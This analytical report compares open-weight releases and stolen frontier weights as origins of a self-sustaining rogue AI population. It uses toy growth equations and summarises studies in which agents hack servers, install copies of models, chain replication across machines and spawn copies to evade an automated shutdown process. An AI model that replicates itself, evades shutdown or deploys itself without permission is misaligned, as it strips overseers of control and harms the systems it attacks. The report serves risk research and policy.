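# Open releases or stolen frontier weights: which is likelier to start a rogue AI population

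## The two origins and what "likelier" means

A rogue AI population is a set of running AI agents that no person or organisation controls and that replaces lost agents with new ones. An agent is an AI model joined to software (a harness) that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Such populations remain hypothetical, but researchers have studied them since at least 2023. One might begin when a developer publishes a capable model for download and copies end up running with nobody in charge. It could also begin when outsiders, insiders or a state steal a stronger, unpublished model from the company that trained it. Which origin is likelier matters for policy because rules about publication do little to prevent theft, and models that are already public are unaffected by better security at a few companies.

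### Weights and the off switch

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to input. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report on open models from the European think tank CFG, puts them at the centre of the debate on openness because they capture what the model has learned. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model without needing anything more from the company that made it.

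*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights file of a top open model at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised AI chips), but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model.

Most people who use a strong model never touch its weights. They send text to the developer's servers and receive text back through an interface called an API. The developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, and an agent that depends on the service then stops. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 break into a test server and set up a working model there. Neither could install itself, since its weights stay with its developer, so the researchers gave both a downloadable Qwen model to install. Anthropic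 and OpenAI could have cut off their own models at any moment, but they had no way to shut down the Qwen copies left behind.

Publishing the weights permanently removes these controls. CFG writes that open-weight models come with "no undo button". People can copy and share the weights indefinitely, and they can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) until its safeguards no longer work. Fine-tuning also sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident.

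Theft gives the thief the same freedom, but fewer people have the weights. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the spread of weights held by a limited group, though they would find it extremely difficult to verify that no other copies existed. Even a developer who deleted a model in good faith might be unable to prove it, because ordinary training leaves many copies and checkpoints on many chips.

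An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A model could be both, but companies with the strongest models usually keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while the best published models lag some way behind. This report therefore compares weaker models that anyone can download with stronger ones that someone would have to steal.

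### What counts as a rogue population

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count active AI systems rather than machines or files. Copying weights to a new server adds nothing to the population until a working agent runs there and can help to add others. A controller and its internal subagents count as one member when they act as one system. New members need not be exact copies of old ones. Agents might run more agents on stolen API keys, install an open-weight model on computers they have hacked, or move their own weights to outside servers. The population grows only while it gains members faster than it loses them.

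The word "rogue" adds the condition that nobody controls the population, which excludes several things that news reports tend to lump together. A single misbehaving agent may delete a database or break into a company, but nothing replaces it once somebody shuts it down. A large group of agents is not a rogue population either, so long as its owner can stop it. If a criminal runs five hundred hacking agents on rented servers, they become a rogue population only if he loses or deliberately gives up the means to stop them, and they keep replacing their losses. Air and colleagues distinguish AI worms that people deploy on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative, but either could end up with nobody in control.

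Unauthorised copies inside a developer's own data centre are a closer case. Robert Wiblin, discussing a 2026 report on such "rogue deployments" by the evaluation group METR, traces the motive to training, in which developers reward models for solving hard problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power helps them do so. The copies may go unnoticed for a while, but the developer owns the machines and can switch them off, and the weights have not left its premises. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of mid-2026, agents acting without permission used a message board in OpenAI's internal infrastructure to coordinate attacks on other organisations' systems, but they too ran on hardware that OpenAI could cut off.

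Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses that incident to distinguish breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape and insider infiltration, which he regards as hypothetical but perhaps near. The language of escape suits a frontier model behind a company's defences, but it fits an open-weight model poorly, because a model anyone can download has nothing to escape from. A reader who watches only for break-outs could therefore miss open releases as an origin.

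Whatever the origin, the population needs a seed: the model and the first running copies from which it grows.

### The case for each origin

The argument that open-weight models are the likelier origin rests on the number of attempts. Thousands of people, in any country, can download a published model without breaking into anything, and some of them will strip out its safeguards. A rogue population starts if just one of them launches agents that go on to sustain themselves. The model has to be capable enough for that, but it need not be the best in the world.

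Published weights are also hard to take away from a population that uses them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, note that an AI worm could either carry its weights or download them again from a public site. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agents downloaded the weights from such a site without anyone suggesting it. A model's abilities can also improve after its release, so a model that is at first too weak to seed a population may later become able to. For example, in February 2025 researchers published s1, a set of a thousand worked examples of reasoning, which made it cheap to turn older downloadable models into ones that reason at length before they answer.

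The argument for stolen frontier weights is that a single attempt could achieve more. A frontier model should be better at getting into computers, earning money and recovering when a plan fails, and even models released within a year of each other can differ greatly. On a task set by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) left a working replica in 6 percent of the runs it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) did so in 81 percent. If the stolen model is that far ahead of the best public one, a few dozen copies might survive where thousands of weaker agents would fail. Defenders would also have had less time to prepare.

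The two arguments have different weak points. Anyone can obtain the open-weight seed, including defenders, who may also have better models. The stolen seed is more powerful, but few people would hold it, and a state or criminal gang that worked hard to steal it would have strong reason to keep it secret and under control. The theft would lead to a rogue population only if someone released the model or lost control of it.

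### How the idea developed

The technical literature starts with *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 METR report by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues. They defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's ability to do four things without help: make money, use it or other resources to obtain computing power, install its own weights and scaffolding (the harness) on new systems and improve them, and recognise when a strategy has failed and try another. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks they considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation. The agents finished only the easiest. In a phishing exercise, for example, one agent researched the wrong person, who shared the target's name. Kinniment and colleagues judged the agents far from capable of replicating in the wild, but did not think their tests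 could rule out that capability in the next generation.

Their definition also deliberately doesn't require a model to be able to steal its own weights, because the weights might leak or somebody else might steal them. So from the start, the concept covered models that had reached the public by any route.

Company policies, by contrast, came to give autonomous replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed it among the capabilities that would trigger a stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. METR, meanwhile, set out "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in 2024. The company policies would in any case have had limited reach, because a company's safeguards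 on its own unpublished models do not apply to a model that another company has put online.

The gap between open and closed models was in dispute by early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model close to the best closed ones. Many researchers thought loss of control was mainly a problem for the leading laboratories. They expected these laboratories, whose models were ahead, to see the danger first and warn everyone else in time to stop dangerous open releases.

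Critics doubted every step of this. Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and there is no agreed standard for what counts as a serious warning. Even if one laboratory did issue a warning, other developers could go on publishing, and a single capable open model is enough to create the risk. Governments had made no commitment to intervene, and California's SB-1047 had met fierce opposition from industry even though its provisions on open models were fairly modest. A ban would have to be worldwide, and countries would have only the months before open models caught up to agree on it. Restricted weights also leak. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on a public file-sharing network within about a week. The critics concluded that nobody had a workable plan for loss of control in open models.

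This argument is persuasive as a claim about prevention but weaker as a forecast, because it shows that uncontrolled agents could get started but not whether they would last. Defenders of the older view replied that well-controlled models in the hands of powerful developers could fight off uncontrolled ones and outcompete them for resources. The critics also did not need to compare open release with theft, since their complaint was about neglect.

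Concern about theft grew alongside this dispute. RAND, an American research organisation, had graded protection for weights by the attackers it could withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) added urgency by warning that if AI systems speed up AI research, dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner and could then spread through stolen or self-exfiltrating models (models that copy their own weights out).

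In 2026, Air and colleagues reported what they believe is the first case of a model hacking a server and copying itself there from start to finish, though the targets were deliberately easy. In October, Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate end to end in simplified tests, and that smaller models might match them by the end of the year if they keep improving at their past rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps from those tests. The results make the open-weight origin harder to dismiss, but they do not show a population surviving attempts to remove it.

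### Three meanings of "likelier"

"Which origin is likelier?" can mean which one starts the first rogue population, accounts for the most agents, or does the most harm. The answers may differ. In the scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, for instance, open release produces the first rogue agents and a stolen model later replaces most of them.

Which origin is likelier to produce the first rogue population depends on timing. If a population needs some minimum level of capability to survive, frontier models will normally reach that level before open-weight models do, and in the interval only a frontier model can seed one. Theft therefore comes first if somebody steals a sufficiently capable model during that interval and it then runs out of control. Once an open-weight model reaches the level, the much larger number of people who could launch one begins to matter. The relevant evidence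 is how well open-weight models replicate against defended systems, how long they take to catch up with the frontier, how often thieves obtain frontier weights, and how many people would actually let agents loose. The interval may already be closing if the minimum is as low as the simplest tests suggest, though real defences could make it a good deal higher.

**The most agents.** This meaning requires choosing a date and counting the agents running then by the weights they use, since a population might start on one model and switch to another. Coming first is an advantage, but it may not last. The count depends on how much hardware each agent needs, how quickly agents add others, and how many agents defenders remove. Small models need less hardware. In a study of cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes, Zhou and Freeman got a model with 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers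 that make up its weights) to run on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They also expect that a population on such devices might take days to double. A stronger model might need scarcer machines and still account for more agents if it is much better at obtaining those machines and avoiding removal.

**The most harm.** Total harm is roughly the number of agents, times the average harm each does in a day, times the number of days they last. With invented figures, 10,000 weak agents that each cause $100 of damage a day do $1 million a day in total, while 200 strong agents that each cause $10,000 do $2 million, despite being far fewer. Barnett similarly argues that some systems able to replicate might spread widely and remain far from capable of large-scale harm. But Kinniment and colleagues warn that even "low-tech" activities such as ransomware and blackmail could do significant damage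 if large populations of agents carried them out on a massive scale. Evidence on replication alone therefore cannot show which origin would lead to more harm. That also requires tests of what each class of model can do in areas such as cyberattack and weapons design, and evidence on whether defenders will have closed the relevant weaknesses by the time the agents arrive.

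## The test a population must pass

Ecologists call a species established in a new country once it can sustain its numbers there. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka adapted ecological arithmetic to AI agents. They describe the result as a toy theory that makes no precise predictions, but it identifies what determines whether a few stolen copies would do better than many weaker ones.

### Agents that work alone

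In the simpler version of the model, each agent tries by itself to add others, for example by breaking into a server and starting a working copy there. The population then changes as follows:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

N is the number of running agents, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. τ (tau) is the average time an attempt takes, which counts as one interval. q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and κ (kappa) is the average number of agents a success adds. μ (mu), the loss rate, is the share of agents that drop out in each interval because defenders shut them down, their access expires or their money runs out.

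In each interval, then, N agents add κqN new ones and lose μN. The population grows if κq is larger than μ, which means that q must exceed a critical success rate:

q_crit = μ/κ

This condition does not depend on the population size, N. A population of a million agents below the critical rate will shrink, just as a population of ten would.

Open release produces many founders and theft only a few, but the founders from theft have a higher q. Open release probably also has a higher κ, since a success can pay for more copies of a smaller model. Either route could have the lower loss rate, because defenders can study a public model in advance, but a stolen model's developer, and probably a government, would be looking for it.

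An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between the number of founders and growth. Each success adds two agents (κ = 2), and a fifth of all agents drop out in each interval (μ = 0.2), so the critical rate is 0.1. Ten thousand open-weight agents start with q = 0.06, and one stolen frontier agent starts with q = 0.3.

| Intervals | Open-weight agents | Stolen-model agents |
|---|---|---|
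| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | about 4,500 | about 55 |
| 20 | about 2,000 | about 3,000 |
| 30 | about 900 | about 163,000 |

The weaker model's population starts out ten thousand times larger, but the stronger model's population overtakes it after about 19 intervals, when each has roughly 2,150 agents.

This result is sensitive to small changes in the numbers. If the open-weight agents had q = 0.12, just above the critical rate, they would grow to about 22,000 in 20 intervals. The stolen model would still overtake them after about 26 intervals, but the open release would already have started a rogue population. The critical rate therefore serves as the minimum capability that determines which origin comes first.

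The example also favors the stolen model by giving both models the same κ and μ. If hardware costs meant that each success added only half an agent on average, the stolen model would need q = 0.4 and would die out. It would also die out if defenders removed more than 60 percent of its agents in each interval.

### Luck at the start

The equation describes averages, but a lone agent may be shut down before it adds any others. Epidemiologists calculate the equivalent risk for infections from the basic reproductive number, R₀, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes. The equivalent of R₀ here is κq/μ, the average number of agents that one agent adds before it drops out. According to *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, an infection with R₀ above 1 still dies out with probability 1/R₀ⁿ, where n is the number of initial cases.

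The stolen model in the example has an R₀ of 3, so a single founder would fail about one time in three. If new agents always arrive in pairs, as a κ of 2 might suggest, the risk is nearer one in two, because the same average growth then depends on fewer successes. With ten founders, the risk is well under 1 percent in both cases. A thief who can afford ten separate copies is therefore unlikely to fail through bad luck, provided that one shutdown cannot remove them all.

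Success may also be very uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated malicious instructions passing between AI agents, and 43 percent of the agents infected early did not infect any others. That is a bad sign for any population with one founder.

A population with an R₀ below 1 eventually dies out, though chance can delay it. Each open-weight founder in the example has an R₀ of 0.6 and would lead to an average of 2.5 agents, including itself. The ten thousand founders would therefore lead to about 25,000 agents in total before the last one stopped, which could be a serious incident but not an established population.

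Studies of biological invasions support the idea that adding founders helps most when there are few of them. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies of plants and animals introduced to new places. In the 11 experiments with suitable raw data, ten times as many founders meant about 11 times the odds of establishment. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 individuals. If AI agents behaved similarly, a thief with a hundred copies would already have much of the benefit of numbers, and an open release with ten thousand copies would have little more.

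But open release also allows many separate launches by people with different skills and software. If each launch had a 1 in 500 chance of taking hold, it would take 500 launches on average to produce a rogue population. The actual number would be hard to predict, and the first success might come on the twentieth launch or the thousandth. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* shows that when each introduction of a disease has a small chance of taking hold, the spread around the average number needed is about as large as the average.

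### Agents that work together

Everything so far assumes that agents do not help each other. In the second version of the model, all N agents work on one shared attempt, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with the size of the group:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate at N_ref, a group size that researchers have tested. The collaboration gain, β (beta), sets how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Crawley and Tanaka derive this form by treating a break-in as a search through branching possibilities. Searching one step deeper eliminates a fixed share of the remaining failures but multiplies the work, so each further improvement needs a much larger group.

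The success rate needed for growth is still μ/κ, now written p_crit. But a group can reach it by getting bigger, without any improvement in the model. The size at which it does so is the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

Suppose a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 percent of the time (p_ref = 0.10), when growth requires 20 percent (p_crit = 0.20). With β = 0.035, each doubling of the group removes only about 2.4 percent of the remaining failures, but the group still reaches the required success rate at about 463 agents. The laboratory would see its small population shrink and might call the model safe, even though a population of 500 would grow. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survive longer in groups.

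In this way, a large number of weak founders can have the advantage. The next table shows how many agents each model's population would need before it could grow. It keeps the earlier success rates for single agents (0.06 and 0.3) and κ = 2, and uses a β of 0.035 for both models. These numbers are also invented.

| Share lost per interval | Success rate needed | Open-weight agents needed | Stolen-model agents needed |
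|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | about 100 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.3 | about 4,550 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.4 | about 372,000 | 82 |

At the original loss rate of 20 percent, the ten thousand open-weight agents that dwindled when they worked alone would now succeed about 32 percent of the time. They would grow slightly faster than the lone stolen agent and start from a population ten thousand times larger. At a loss rate of 60 percent, the open-weight agents would still grow in number, while the stolen agent would only break even. At 80 percent, stolen weights would have the advantage again, because a hundred stolen copies would be enough, while ten thousand open-weight agents would be far too few.

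There are two reasons to doubt that collaboration would help open release this much. First, N should count only agents that cooperate. Thousands of strangers might launch ten thousand agents with different instructions and no shared memory. If those agents formed a hundred separate groups of a hundred, each group would have to meet the threshold on its own, and all of them would shrink at a loss rate of 60 percent. From the start, a thief's copies would be under one person's direction and could share what they learned.

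The model also assumes that one joint success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. That might be true if the agents found a flaw that gave them access to a huge number of machines. But if a success gave them only one company's network, with room for 50 agents, small populations would have the advantage, because a group of ten thousand would lose 2,000 agents in an interval and gain 50 at most.

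### How much collaboration helps

In the example with a 20 percent loss rate, ten thousand open-weight agents reach the threshold only if the collaboration gain, β, is above roughly 0.005. As a consistency check, Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can write a working exploit for a known software flaw. They got values of β between 0.025 and 0.069. But each fit used just three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and many other curves would pass through the same points.

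Larger groups have worked on ordinary software tasks. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) raised the average test-pass rate on five hard programming tasks from 19 to 29 percent by going from 1 agent to 128. On one task, 1,024 agents reached 55 percent, compared with 34 percent for a single agent. In the formula above, these gains correspond to a β of about 0.03 and 0.06, close to the values for exploits. But the tasks were quite different from taking over computers, and nobody was trying to remove the agents.

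Commentators disagree about how far such gains will go. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* suggests that large groups may be a new way to turn computing power into performance, "at least up to a point". Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly add speed and that their benefit on harder problems fades very quickly. Speed would still help a rogue population, because if defenders remove the same number of agents each day, a group that finishes each attempt in half the time loses about half as many agents per attempt.

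It is also unclear whether open-weight or stolen models would gain more from teamwork. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared 260 arrangements of agents with the same tools and computing budgets. A single agent's performance was the best predictor of whether teamwork would help, and they identified a level of ability beyond which it stopped helping. That favours weaker open-weight models. But Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, and a stolen model could retain that training.

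Very large groups may get in their own way. Crawley and Tanaka tried several alternatives to their assumption that useful work grows in step with the number of agents:

- If work grows more slowly than the group because agents duplicate effort, the threshold in their example rises from 463 to about 1,714.
- If a shared channel or coordinator becomes a bottleneck, the threshold is about 550. With a slightly smaller collaboration gain (below about 0.026), no group of any size would grow.
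- If crowding makes large groups worse at the task, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow, and larger ones shrink back.

Tanaka's own laboratory has seen crowding in an experiment called the Flag Game, where each agent sees part of a national flag and the group must agree on the country. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* gives the best group size as 16; larger groups split into rival camps. Crowding should hinder computer break-ins less, since one agent can succeed without persuading the rest. Agents that can divide into independent teams would also avoid the worst of the crowding but lose some of the benefit of numbers.

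### Losses that come in bursts

Both versions of the model remove the same share of agents in every interval. Real defenders would probably do little until they understood what they were facing, then remove many agents at once. Such swings can endanger even a population that grows on average. In *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral*, a simulated plant population grew by about 9 percent a year on average, yet had a 47 percent chance of falling below a danger level of 200 plants within 50 years, because a run of bad years was enough to shrink it that far.

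Bursts are most dangerous to a population that is still small or lives in one place. Ten stolen copies on a single rented cluster could all disappear in an afternoon, whatever their success rate. They would be harder to stop once they had spread. In the first example, a sweep every ten intervals would have to remove about 98 percent of the stolen agents to cancel their growth. Agents from an open release would start in many places, so no single shutdown would reach them all. They might still share a weakness if most of them used the same model and harness.

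The loss rate could also rise with the size of the population, because ten thousand agents are more likely to attract a coordinated response than ten. At the start, this would hurt a population from an open release more than one from stolen weights. A small population running on stolen weights might go unnoticed until it had grown, unless the model's developer already knew about the theft.

### A limited supply of computers

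The equations put no limit on a population's growth, but in practice the easiest computers are taken first, and the rest are harder to take. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm run by an open-weight model on an isolated network of 33 machines. In 15 trials of seven days each, it spread to an average of about 20 machines. Growth was roughly linear at first and slowed as the remaining machines proved harder to take, so even this favourable setting did not produce the exponential growth in the equations. Because every machine had a planted weakness and there were no defenders, the experiment could not show whether the worm would have outpaced removal.

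Scarcity makes arriving first important, but a later population can still displace the first. Suppose an open-weight population with q = 0.15 has filled the available machines, so that it only just replaces its losses. With μ = 0.2, κ must have fallen from 2 to about 1.33. A stolen model with q = 0.3 could still grow there, but at half its earlier rate. As it took more machines, κ would fall towards 0.67, and the open-weight agents could no longer replace themselves. Open release would have started the first rogue population, but theft would account for most of the agents later on, as in the *AI 2027* rogue replication scenario.

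This outcome depends on both models competing for the same hardware. If the open-weight model could run on cheap devices that the frontier model could not use, both populations might last.

### Success rates that change

A single value of q for ten thousand open-weight agents hides the differences between them. Suppose 9,900 have q = 0.059 and the other 100 have q = 0.15 because someone gave them a better harness. The average is still 0.06, below the critical rate of 0.1, so the total shrinks at first. But the 100 better agents grow to about 740 after 20 intervals and nearly 15,000 after 50. Crawley and Tanaka exclude this case by assuming that the mix of agents stays fixed. That is reasonable for a laboratory that runs one system, but much less so for a model that anyone can modify.

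Agents may also improve before they disappear. *Influenza emergence in the face of evolutionary constraints* considers a virus strain that spreads too poorly to cause an epidemic but may acquire a helpful mutation before it dies out. Open-weight agents could similarly benefit from a new fine-tuning method or better tools. A large declining population has more chances to improve than a small one. If the success rate needs only a modest increase, from 0.06 to just over 0.1 in the example, a large number of founders could matter even when their initial rate is too low.

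### Values nobody has measured

Tests like those of Air and colleagues come closest to measuring q, although their targets were easier than most real ones. No good values exist for κ and μ. Researchers have begun to include losses in their tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a replication test in which an automatic process periodically shuts down some of the running services. A scheduled process is much more predictable than a security team that investigates and changes its methods, so the test gives little idea of the loss rate a rogue population would face.

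Projections can look more certain than this evidence allows. *AgentWorm* (2026), which models malicious instructions spreading among existing agents, projects that about 95 percent of all agents end up infected if clean-up reaches 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. The equations above are just as sensitive to the assumed loss rate. With κ = 2, a loss rate of 5 percent would put the critical success rate at 0.025, low enough for both models in the first example to grow alone, while a loss rate of 70 percent would put it at 0.35, too high for either to do so.

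## What each origin supplies in capability

Several groups have tested open-weight and frontier models on the same tasks and found that the gap between the two depends heavily on the task. By 2024, some open-weight models could copy themselves to a machine they had access to. Open-weight models remain much further behind frontier models in long attacks and attacks on well-protected software.

### Hacking a server and copying the model

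The most direct comparison comes from Air and colleagues at Palisade Research. In each run, an agent started on one simulated computer and had to reach a second, which ran a web application with a security flaw. A single prompt told it to break in, find login details and install a working copy of a model and its harness on the second machine. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt, some of which presented the job as a security contest or a safety evaluation.

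Each run had eight milestones. The first four covered the break-in: finding the application, getting a username and password, logging in, and gaining full control of the machine. The other four covered the copying: locating the model's files, moving the weights, starting the model, and getting an answer from it. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered.

The targets were deliberately easy. Each had a single flaw of a common type, no defences, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. The table shows the results for the first target and excludes runs in which the model refused.

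| Model | Type | Runs without a refusal | Working replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 6% |
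| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 36 | 81% |

Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, thus did as well as GPT-5.4 and better than every closed model from 2025. But the samples are small. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 22 to 47 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 20 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4, so either could be well ahead of the other. The interval for Opus 4.6 is 65 to 90 percent, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

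The two groups worked under slightly different conditions. The closed models did the whole job in one session with a custom harness, while the open-weight models used ready-made coding harnesses, and the agent that broke in handed the copying to a second agent. The closed models also installed Qwen3.5-122B (about 119 gigabytes) rather than copies of themselves. A stolen Opus 4.6 would have to move and start its own weights, which are probably much larger. The 81 percent therefore measures Opus 4.6's skill at breaking in and installing a mid-sized open model, and its rate of copying itself could be lower.

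### Where the runs failed

Breaking in was often easier than installing a working copy. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 of its runs and started the model in 26, but the new copy answered in only 6. Three months later, Opus 4.6 got an answer in 29 of the 34 runs in which it started the model. Almost all of the rise in the success rate, from 16 to 81 percent, came from better installation, and most of that came from getting the model to answer once it had started.

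The open-weight models did worse than Opus 4.6 at both breaking in and copying themselves. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control in 58 percent of its runs and left a working replica in 57 percent of those. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 97 and 83 percent, so the break-in accounts for a little more than half of the gap between the two models. Qwen3.6-35B broke in more often than Qwen3.6-27B, in 81 percent of its runs, but usually failed to finish the copy.

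Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the handover to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of context, the amount of text a model can keep in view. A better harness might fix both. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, says that changes to the harness alone raised a leading model's success on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. To solve a quarter of the tasks, the improved version needed about 13 percent as much text processing as the ordinary one. Many people can experiment with harnesses for open-weight models, but a thief could use any harness the public developed, so such improvements would narrow the gap only if weaker models gained more from them.

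A population also needs copies that can make further copies. To test this, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, with vulnerable machines in the United States, Finland and India as targets. After one prompt, the model broke into the first target and installed a copy of itself, and each new copy did the same to the next target until the third was running a working copy. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it although the last copy could have continued.

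One chain shows that this is possible but doesn't establish how often it would happen. If each hop succeeded independently 33 percent of the time, an unbroken chain of three would happen about once in 27 tries. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, excluding runs with a refusal, the first hop succeeded 19 percent of the time, the second 9 percent and the third 6 percent. The copies were no worse at breaking in, gaining full control more than 90 percent of the time, but most of their runs failed during installation.

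### Copying with access already granted

Earlier tests did not require agents to hack into other machines. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gave each agent the credentials for a second machine and told it to replicate itself there. The agent had to move its weights and harness, install missing software, some of which the researchers had deliberately left unlisted, and start a copy that could run without the original. They tested 32 models ten times each, and 11 models succeeded at least once.

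The two best models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Large, both released in 2024, copied themselves seven times out of ten. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. So copying has not required a frontier model for some time, provided a machine is available.

Pan and colleagues also checked how well LiveBench, a general benchmark, predicted success at replication. No model with an average score below 39 replicated, and above that level higher-scoring models tended to do better. But the correlation was 0.69, so the benchmark accounted for only about half of the variation between models. Qwen2.5-32B matched a model almost four times its size. A gap of a few points on a general benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much two models will differ in replication.

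RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI researchers published in 2025, covers more of the process but splits it into separate tasks in four areas, which are getting money and computing power, obtaining weights, installing a model on new machines, and keeping it running there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. This standard is lenient, since a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt would meet it, but it makes some sense for a population whose agents can keep trying, provided that failed attempts do not get them caught.

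AISI found that the best success rate on 11 of these tasks rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025. The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as passing an identity check and buying computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. AISI concluded at the time that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. Models have since overcome some of these weaknesses, as the progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows, but neither experiment tested whether agents could keep their access.

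A more unusual test points to a similar minimum level of ability. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked models to write a program that trains a tiny language model, which must then write out the same program. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B). None of the eighteen models in a third group, mostly smaller and run in compressed form, succeeded. The tiny models could only reproduce, so they pose no threat themselves. But the task requires sustained, exact programming, and among the mid-sized open models only the strongest managed it.

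### Replication nobody asked for

In all of these tests, researchers told the agent to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, examined whether agents would do so without the instruction. Each agent was responsible for an online service and was told to keep response times healthy as demand rose. It could add copies of itself to share the work. Most of the models added copies, but they differed in how often they made more than they needed. Over ten trials each, Qwen2.5-72B always did and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

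In a second scenario, an automatic process kept shutting copies down, and the agent had to keep the service available. The pattern reversed, with Claude Sonnet 4 making too many copies in nine of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none. Restraint under ordinary conditions therefore did not predict how a model behaved when copies were being shut down.

This second scenario also tested whether an agent could recognise a failed strategy, a skill that matters for survival. The process would remove any copies added to the original group, so the agent had to set up a separate group that the process couldn't reach. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports results for 21 model variants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate group in seven of ten trials and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, did so in five. Most of the others rarely or never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies over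 its ten trials but escaped the shutdowns only twice. The best closed model therefore had only a small lead in this skill, though all of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

The results are weaker evidence of spontaneous replication than they might seem. A human engineer would normally add copies to an overloaded service, and the cluster's software does the copying after a single command. A new copy of a Claude agent in these tests still depended on Anthropic's servers, because its weights had not moved. When Zhang and colleagues forbade agents to use extra resources, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two trials out of ten instead of nine. Adding a threat of shutdown raised that only to three, which is weak support for their view that such threats can override a prohibition.

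Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own evaluations. A model's inclination to replicate probably matters less than its ability in comparing the two origins, because anyone who has the weights can tell the model to spread or train it to do so unprompted, whether they downloaded the weights or stole them.

### Longer attacks and harder targets

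Frontier models' lead is larger when an attack has many stages. AISI tests this on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI also gives models 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program.

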